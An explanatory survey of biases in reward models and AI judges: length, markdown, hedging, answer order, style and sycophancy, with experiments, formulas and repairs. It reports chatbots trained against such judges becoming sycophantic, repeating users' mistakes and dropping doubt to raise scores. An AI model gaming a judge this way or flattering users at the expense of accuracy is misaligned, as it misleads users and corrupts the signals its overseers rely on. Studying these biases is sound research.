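# Biases shared by reward models and AI judges of text, images and video

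## How preference judges work and what counts as a bias

Preference judges are learned systems that score or compare the outputs of AI models in place of a person. Developers use them because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot or an image generator takes far more judgements than people can supply. A reward model is a neural network trained on records of people's choices to give each output a score. An AI judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, prompted to grade outputs or pick the better of two.

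Both kinds of judge agree with people often enough to be useful, but they also respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as the length of an answer, a flattering tone or the race of a person in a picture. One careless human rater does limited damage because other raters make different mistakes, whereas a single judge that scores every output makes the same mistake each time.

### From choices to a score

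A rater sees a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks one. The dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected one, and records of this sort are called preference data. Nobody writes down how good either output was. To get a number out of such records, most reward models use a method for ranking contestants from paired contests, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

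P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores, A should win 50% of the time. A gap of 0.41 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.66), or about 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The 0.41 figure comes from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), which tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, on questions about politics. On one batch of prompts, answers with triple spaces between the words scored 0.41 higher on average than the same answers with normal spacing. If every pair had that gap, the extra spaces would raise an answer's expected win rate from 50% to about 60%.

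Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty for each pair as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). If the chosen output scores 0.41 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.51; if it scores 0.41 lower, the penalty is 0.92. The network can lower this penalty by using any feature that helps distinguish chosen outputs from rejected ones, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing.

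The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. This is why, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct.

The formula also makes assumptions about raters, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each output has a fixed true value, and each rater adds a personal error to the value of each output and picks the higher total. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, so the sigmoid gives the chance that the gap in true value outweighs the gap in error. Under these assumptions, personal quirks cancel out, but a leaning that most raters share does not, because the model has no separate term for it. If most raters pick the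 longer answer when in doubt, the fitted r counts length as part of an answer's value.

Sparse data can also introduce bias. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Sun and colleagues point out that in the data behind a reward model, by contrast, a given answer typically appears in one comparison. One vote reveals little about an answer, so the reward model has to rely on features the answer shares with others. This lets it score answers nobody has rated, but can also lead it to treat a superficial feature as a sign of quality.

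### The kinds of judge and their uses

Developers usually build a reward model for text from an ordinary language model. They add a small output layer that produces one number, then train the model on preference data. Skywork-V2-8B was built this way from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Reward models for images are trained the same way but start from different models. Many start from CLIP, which matches pictures to captions by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the two lists are. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) retrained CLIP on the choices of people who typed a prompt into a web app and then picked one of two pictures. The resulting model, PickScore, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 56.8% for random guessing and 68.0% for human experts, who did not know what the user had in mind. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues) started from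 BLIP, another model of pictures and text, and had trained annotators rank between four and nine pictures per prompt. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPS, which gives separate scores for aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall preference. The HPS series used CLIP until *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) switched to Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, on the ground that CLIP and BLIP extract too little from a picture.

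| Image reward model | Starting point | Who chose | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | Web-app users, on their own prompts | 583,747 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Trained annotators | 136,892 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | Annotators, ten per pair | about 798,000 |
| MPS | CLIP | Annotators, three per pair | 918,315 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | Annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, and Midjourney users | 1.17 million |

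Human annotators often disagree about which output is better. In ImageReward's data, two annotators gave the same verdict on about 65% of pairs. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 59.9% in the data for HPSv2 and 76.5% in their own. This disagreement limits how accurate a judge can be, but it is noise, which does not by itself favour any particular feature.

Prompted AI judges need no preference data of their own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of them in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They distinguished three set-ups, in which the judge compares two answers, grades one answer alone, or grades with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent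 verdict in only 65% of cases, and it usually erred towards whichever answer came first. A model that scores one answer at a time cannot have this bias in the same form. To counter it, the researchers proposed running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer won twice.

The boundary between reward models and AI judges has blurred. Generative reward models write a critique before they give a verdict, and developers now train them with reinforcement learning (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). For judges of vision-language models, *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) still separates networks with a numerical output layer from models that generate their verdict as text.

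In training, the policy (the model that produces the outputs) generates answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N involves no training. The policy generates N outputs and the developer keeps the one with the top score, as Xu and colleagues did with 64 pictures per prompt. Developers also filter datasets by score before they train a new model on them. Leaderboards turn a judge's verdicts into win rates. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 as the judge for the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. AI judges can also replace raters by labelling the preference data used to train a reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes both this practice and the use of AI judges' verdicts directly as rewards.

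The same bias does different harm in each place. On a leaderboard, it can rank the wrong model first. In a filter, it changes the next model's training data, and in labelling it can pass from one judge to another. Training and best-of-N select for whatever raises the score, which can considerably enlarge a small bias.

### Measuring a preference for one feature

A bias is a judge's consistent preference for a feature that does not make the output better for the task. Comparing the average scores of outputs with and without a feature can give a misleading picture of bias, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows. If the negative film reviews in a test set contain more typos than the positive ones, a judge that ignores sentiment and penalizes only typos will still score the positive reviews higher on average.

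Researchers therefore prefer counterfactual pairs: two versions of one output that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Bias strength is the average difference in score between the two versions. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, for a feature F,

bias strength(F) = average over prompts x and pairs of [r(x, version with F) − r(x, version without F)]

For a judge that picks winners without giving scores, bias strength is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with F, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means no preference.

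The two versions may differ in more than the feature under test, because a language model usually writes the second one and tends to tidy up as it goes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever feature they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite would then measure the combined effect of the feature and the tidying. They therefore have the model change the feature and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so the effect of the correction cancels out. They prove that this method gives the right answer if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature under test. Wang and colleagues took the simpler precaution of using rewriting models from three companies, reasoning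 that three rewriters are less likely to share a side effect.

Testing image judges for bias requires matched sets of pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used sets of images that vary a person's apparent race or gender and keep the rest of the scene constant. They also rescaled every judge's scores to the same mean and spread. Without such rescaling, a score gap of 0.41 can reflect a stronger preference in one judge than in another.

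The strength of a bias also depends on the prompts. On 512 varied prompts, Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold type but not lists. On 64 prompts asking for everyday how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. A bias that averages close to zero across varied prompts can therefore still be strong on one kind of prompt.

### The need for an outside standard

A positive bias strength means that a judge rewards a feature, but a good judge should reward many features. For example, it should have a large positive bias strength for correctness. To call a preference a bias, researchers need a standard that does not come from the judge they are testing.

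In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human verdicts on each of 100 counterfactual pairs for each of five features, and used the majority verdict. The results show that the strength of a judge's preference is, on its own, a poor guide to bias. The judges preferred list-formatted answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. For vague answers and for needless jargon, they disagreed on more than 50%.

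Wang and colleagues used a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted a feature as a bias when it raised the reward model's score but the second judge preferred the version with it less than half the time. Triple spacing qualified, since the second judge preferred it in only 3% of pairs. Using a second judge takes little effort, but it would miss a bias that both judges share. The team also checked by hand that people would object to the remaining features.

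When answers are either right or wrong, the standard can be stricter. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares each wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a short correct answer and a long correct one. It requires only that length alone never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, so a judge can fail by penalising long answers as well as by rewarding them. Few creative or conversational tasks offer such a clear standard. For race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues instead appeal to the norm that when a prompt doesn't specify a person's identity, identity should not affect a score meant to measure the picture's quality.

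The definition of a bias has to include the task, and length is the clearest example. A longer how-to guide may contain a step the reader was missing. Zheng and colleagues tested extra length that added no information by having GPT-4 rephrase a numbered list and paste the copy above the original. Of their three judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. The task also matters when judges favor attractive images. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes even when it followed the prompt less closely. That may suit someone who wants a striking poster, but not someone who asked for exactly two boats on a river.

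### Raters, data and judge

The explanation that a judge is biased because people are combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Raters may favour a feature for its own sake, which we can test by asking them to judge counterfactual pairs, where only that feature differs. The feature may correlate with being chosen in the preference data, which we can check by counting the records. The trained judge may reward the feature when nothing else changes, which we can test by having it score counterfactual pairs.

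Any one of these can occur without the others. If raters care only about completeness, and complete answers tend to be long, length will predict their choices, and a judge trained on those choices may reward padding. Raters may also be biased toward a feature without their choices showing it, because the pairs they saw never differed in that feature. A judge may also get a preference from its design or from the model it was trained from. Abdel Magid and colleagues list architecture and training procedure as possible sources, along with raters and the choice of pictures and prompts.

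Bharadwaj and colleagues compared training labels, human verdicts and reward models' preferences for the same features, and found that they differed. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers used jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time, slightly more than chance. On the edited pairs, the trained reward models nonetheless preferred jargon far more often than people did. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with winning in human verdicts (−0.12 on average) but positively in a reward model's (+0.36).

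They interpret these numbers as evidence that training amplifies weak patterns in the data, but other explanations also fit. Different people judged the edited pairs and supplied the choices in the training data, so the original raters may have liked jargon more than the later ones did. A correlation also cannot show whether the preference came from the training data or from the underlying language model. Finding out would require changing the data and retraining the judge.

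## Tests on rewritten answers: length, formatting and confidence

Two of the three early AI judges that Zheng and colleagues tested nearly always preferred a padded answer, and developers have since tried to train such preferences out of their reward models. To see how well this worked, Fein and colleagues gave five reward models answers that differed in length or hesitancy, and questions that listed their options in different orders. The oldest model, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four perform at or near the state of the art. Three of these come from Skywork and share a training pipeline. Skywork-V2-8B is built on Llama, while the other two are built on Qwen and have 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fifth model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

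### Correct solutions made longer

The mathematics problems in the length test come from GSM8K. For each problem, the researchers generated 100 solutions with Llama 3.1 8B and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. They then told the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer by adding explanation and context without changing the answer, and these longer versions averaged 477 words. Accuracy is the share of problems on which a reward model scores the correct solution above the wrong one, and length alone should not change it.

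| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the two solutions have similar lengths, so its 84% with long solutions comes from a preference for length, not an ability to judge arithmetic. The four newer models can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but they favor shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B picks the correct solution four times in five when that solution is short, but only slightly more than half the time when it is long.

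Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. This is an inference, because they tested no model trained on an uncurated version of the same data. In a similar earlier case, the company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases of an older one, including length bias. Reber and colleagues measured both models with their double rewrites and found that length bias had improved less than a comparison of average scores suggested. The new model also seemed to have started penalising complexity.

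The reversal occurs with solutions that a language model has deliberately padded, and it largely disappears among ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues also had the reward models score 64 unedited answers to each prompt. On arithmetic, the correlation between length and score was 0.30 for DeBERTa and ranged from −0.02 to 0.03 for the newer models. On general chat prompts, it was 0.17 for DeBERTa and ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 for the others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found no length bias in a Skywork model, but did find it in the three other judges it compared.

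Skywork's developers present their models as resistant to style biases, but the models were less accurate when the wrong answer was presented more elaborately than the right one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how elaborately right and wrong answers are presented. Skywork-Qwen-8B picked the right answer 91.9% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate presentation, but 70.1% of the time when the wrong one did. Between the same two conditions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 54.8%. So the same model can mark down a padded arithmetic solution and still favour elaborate presentation on other tasks.

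### Hedging, option order, the user's opinion and model style

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong ones. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

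Wrong answers also scored better without the hedge, with Skywork-V2-8B scoring the hedged version higher in at most 10% of cases on any of the four sets. This pattern depended little on whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. Even on questions where it had ranked a wrong answer first, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 87% to 100% of the time. A policy trained against such a model would score higher by dropping its expressions of doubt, whether or not its answers were right.

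Reward models score answers one at a time, but order can affect them too when the question contains a list of options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. For Skywork-V2-8B, the standard deviation was 0.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 7.6 points on arithmetic. For DeBERTa, it was 27.7 points on arithmetic. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, DeBERTa did better with the correct one last, while the newer models tended to do better with it first.

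The sycophancy test adds "I think the answer is X" to the user's question. The researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion meant abandoning a correct verdict. Skywork-Qwen-8B did this least often, in 24% of cases, while AllenAI-Llama-8B did it in 58% and DeBERTa, the worst, in 63%. When the user's suggestion was right, the newer models agreed with it 84% to nearly 100% of the time.

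For style, the researchers asked whether reward models prefer text that sounds like a particular language model. They first measured how probable an answer y to a prompt x is under a language model m, per byte of text. They then subtracted the median of the same measure over the other models in a panel of ten:

style score(m) = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other models

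A high value means the answer is more typical of m than of the rest. Across 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, this value correlated weakly with the reward on average (mean absolute correlation of 0.08 to 0.12). The correlation was sometimes much larger for single language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

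Fein and colleagues describe this as contamination of the reward by style, but the test uses no counterfactual pairs, and answers typical of one model may simply be better. For example, the three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, a much older model whose answers may well be worse.

### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the biases without retraining. As a reward model reads an answer, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The output layer computes the score from one list, h, which the last layer produces at the end of the answer. The repair changes h just before the output layer uses it.

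To correct for length, the researchers collect h for many long correct solutions and for the short versions of the same solutions. They average each group, subtract the short average from the long one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p along which long and short solutions differ most clearly on average. For every new answer, they measure how far h extends along p and remove that part:

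h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Nearly all of the experiments use α = 1, which removes the entire component of h along p. The output layer then computes the score from h′ instead of h.

Suppose h had only two numbers, and a long solution produced (3, 4) while an equally good short one produced (1, 4). The direction between them is (1, 0). If the output layer multiplies the first number by −0.5 and adds the second, the long solution scores 2.5 and the short one 3.5. The repair sets the first number to zero in both, so each scores 4. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular, so that no component is subtracted twice.

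On the arithmetic test, the repair raised accuracy with long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Accuracy with short solutions hardly changed. Skywork-V2-8B gained only two points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as one would expect of a model that had relied on length. The average penalty for hedging dropped from 22.6 points to about zero. The repair affected sensitivity to order less consistently. On arithmetic, the variation across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa but stayed the same for Skywork-V2-8B.

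Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In one experiment, researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured how closely a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with getting the question right. At full strength, the repair raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B, which was better calibrated before the repair.

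The repair lowered general accuracy only slightly, with the five models' average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3% when all the corrections were applied together. The practical gain was also small. When each reward model picked the best of 64 arithmetic solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. This fits the earlier finding that length barely affects newer models' scores among ordinary candidates.

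A cruder version of the idea is to subtract the average difference between formatted and plain answers at every layer of a reward model. In *SteerRM* (2026), this reduced accuracy almost to chance because the difference also carried information about content. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that even removing a bias cleanly may not be enough, since a policy can then shift to other biases.

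### Why some biases resist the repair

Fein and colleagues ran a second test to look for the reason. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish two kinds of answer by their activations, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

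Removing a single direction lowered the AUC for length in AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.996 to 0.509, so that direction had held almost all the information the classifier could use. Results for hedging were similar in all five models, with AUC between 0.81 and 1 before the removal and between 0.52 and 0.56 after it. Order was harder to detect in some models, but its AUC also fell almost to chance after one removal. The main exception was length in the smallest Skywork model, where AUC was still 0.77 after the removal.

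For sycophancy, the classifier mostly could not distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong, with AUC between 0.49 and 0.77 from the start. The activations seem to represent both cases as agreement, so removing agreement removes the helpful kind along with the harmful kind. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on arithmetic, the repair cut the share of cases in which a user's correct hint corrected a wrong verdict from 96% to 28%. It also raised the share of cases in which the model gave in to a wrong hint from 76% to 89%. On some other sets of questions, the repair reduced harmful agreement but usually reduced helpful agreement too.

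A reward model can ignore padding and still identify correct solutions, but whether it should reward agreement with the user depends on whether the user is right.

The evidence on style is weaker. Fein and colleagues argue that a single direction cannot capture style, because it is mixed up with content and may have several sources. The classifier's AUC for style started lower, between 0.66 and 0.85, but fell after one removal to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length. This test therefore gives little reason to put style in a different class from length.

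### Markdown, length and order in AI judges

Prompted AI judges also respond to presentation, and the strongest effect comes from markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five general models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. For 50 questions, Soumik had a language model write the same content in markdown and in plain prose, then showed the judges each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with a given feature, such as markdown, minus the share for the version without it. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. Without ties, a score of 0.76 means that the judge picked markdown 88% of the time.

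| AI judge | Markdown, all questions | Markdown, mathematics | Markdown, creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Some of this may be sound judgement, since headings and lists help more in a technical answer than in a story. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are too few to settle what readers want, particularly as these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the gap between their 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's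 97%. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, by contrast, people mostly shared the judges' preference for lists.

Soumik tested for order bias with two identical answers, and no judge's score exceeded 0.04. This test is easy because the judge can call a tie. The judges that Zheng and colleagues studied in 2023 also passed it, despite their strong order bias on answers that differed. Soumik's other results suggest that order still mattered. When he ran real comparisons in both orders and counted disagreements between the two orders as ties, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%.

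Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, provide better evidence that order bias has faded. They swapped the order of answers that differed in quality and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when a judge sees the same prompt twice. The figure was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6% for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the bias was present in all eight typed decision models they tested, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option without writing any text. Swapping the answers changed up to 24% of these models' verdicts. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities cancels the effect.

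The results on length are less settled. In Soumik's test, three judges preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding, much as the newer reward models do. They could detect this only because they padded the better answer. Many tests pad only the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalises padding look unbiased or even unusually accurate.

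The results also depend on what the extra words are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred an elaborated answer to a terse one with equal content in 100% of pairs, but marked answers down for obvious filler. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges by another method and found none above 0.011, with GPT-4o-mini the highest at 0.010. The same judge's preference is therefore extreme by one measure and negligible by the other. The second paper warns against generalising from its results because it used only one rubric and one way of measuring length.

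Soumik also tried nine ways of making the judges more reliable. On ordinary chatbot comparisons, the most effective was to have the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, with the two answers shown in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But some of the biases grew. Claude's preference for markdown went from 0.68 to 0.73, and its length score from −0.12 to 0.14. GPT-4o's length score went from −0.04 to 0.28. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while relying more on length or formatting.

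Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the markdown score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge. Judging each pair of answers in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, because every disagreement between the two orders counted as a tie.

### What rewrites cannot show

A rewrite can fail to change even the feature it targets. For his length test, Soumik asked a model to expand 50 answers, but 16 of the expansions came out shorter than the originals. He counted whichever version was actually longer as the long answer, so in those 16 pairs the long answer is the original, with no added filler. The score therefore mixes a preference for padding with a preference for originals over shortened rewrites.

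In the arithmetic test of Fein and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B added about 300 words to each correct solution. A small model could introduce a confusing step or a mistake in that much text, which would justify a lower score from the reward model. The repair's success does not rule this out, because the direction it removes contains every average difference between the long and short versions, including any loss of clarity. The double rewrites of Reber and colleagues would not help here, because mistakes that appear only when a model lengthens an answer do not cancel out. Their method still gave much smaller length effects than a comparison of average scores did, and they suggest that reported length bias may result largely from comparing average scores.

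Lukassen and colleagues had the same problem when they tested tone. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better of two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. But the two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can easily reduce. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Where almost every verdict changed, either the answers are hard for any model to judge or the rewrites changed more than the tone. Finding out which would require human verdicts on the same pairs.

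Even a perfect rewrite shows only that a judge responds to a feature, not what caused the response. Comparing the five reward models gives a rough indication of the cause. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-V2-8B both start from Llama 3.1 8B, yet the first loses 25 points on long solutions and the second 7.5, so the starting model alone cannot explain the penalty. The three Skywork models start from different language models but share a training pipeline, and they all lose between 7.5 and 13.9 points. This suggests that the penalty comes from training, but the pipeline includes the raters' choices, the data filtering and the training method, and the scores do not separate their effects.

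## Agreement with the user and human-like talk

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Fein and colleagues could not remove it cleanly because it overlaps with justified agreement. This overlap also makes sycophancy harder to measure, because researchers must know whether the user is right before they can count an agreeing answer as a fault.

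### Two ways to test a judge

One test, which Fein and colleagues used, has the judge score a correct answer C and a wrong answer W twice, with and without the user's opinion that W is right. The added opinion may raise or lower both scores together, so what matters is the change in the gap between them:

shift towards the user = [r(W) − r(C)] with the opinion − [r(W) − r(C)] without it

Suppose a judge gives the correct answer C a score of 1.2 and the wrong answer W a score of 0.4 on the plain question, but gives them 0.9 and 1.3 once the user has sided with W. W's score minus C's rises from −0.8 to +0.4, a shift of 1.2, and the judge now picks the wrong answer. Since the answers are the same, the user's opinion must have caused the shift.

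In the other test, the user states a false belief, and the judge compares two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. It compared three replies to each of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a longer correction that explained the error, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the longer correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

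The 95% figure comes from an uneven comparison. The bare corrections gave no details, while each agreeing reply was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. A judge that scored only detail and fluency might have made much the same choices. The longer corrections were a fairer match, although they were not selected the same way. Sharma and colleagues made the agreeing replies strong to imitate what a highly capable but sycophantic model might write.

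### What raters choose

Sharma and colleagues also had five crowdworkers compare each pair of replies, the agreeing one and the longer correction. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's false belief and could not look anything up. The result therefore shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool a rater, but it does not show that people like it when a chatbot agrees with them.

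To find out whether ordinary preference data rewards agreement, the team analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature got a value φ of +1, −1 or 0, depending on which answer had more of it. The researchers then estimated a weight α for each feature:

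P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points (a weight of roughly 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

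But an answer may match the user's beliefs because those beliefs are true. To separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with other claims, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model label the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Their margin is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

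| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

These results confirm the direction that Sharma and colleagues found, but they make it harder to blame sycophancy on a general human taste for agreement. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people prefer agreement mainly where it is often appropriate. That does not describe Chatbot Arena well, because invalid moral claims produced one of the largest margins there. The researchers suggest that the instructions matter, since a Chatbot Arena voter may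 just pick a personal favourite, while Community Alignment may lead annotators to think more explicitly about values. The margins are not adjusted for length or other features that may accompany agreement.

Even a weak preference for agreement in the data could produce a sycophantic judge. If most of the users' claims are valid, raters will rightly reward agreement, and a reward model may learn to reward it whether or not the claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it.

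Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they used the Claude 2 reward model to select a chatbot's answers and to train it. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. However, the chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model picked when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their tastes. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed too.

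An AI judge's instructions can lead it to favour agreement, even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model against judges using 20 such sets of criteria, and against judges told to value the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group, 36.9% with the second and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, especially as the team had picked the 20 values as likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

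### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

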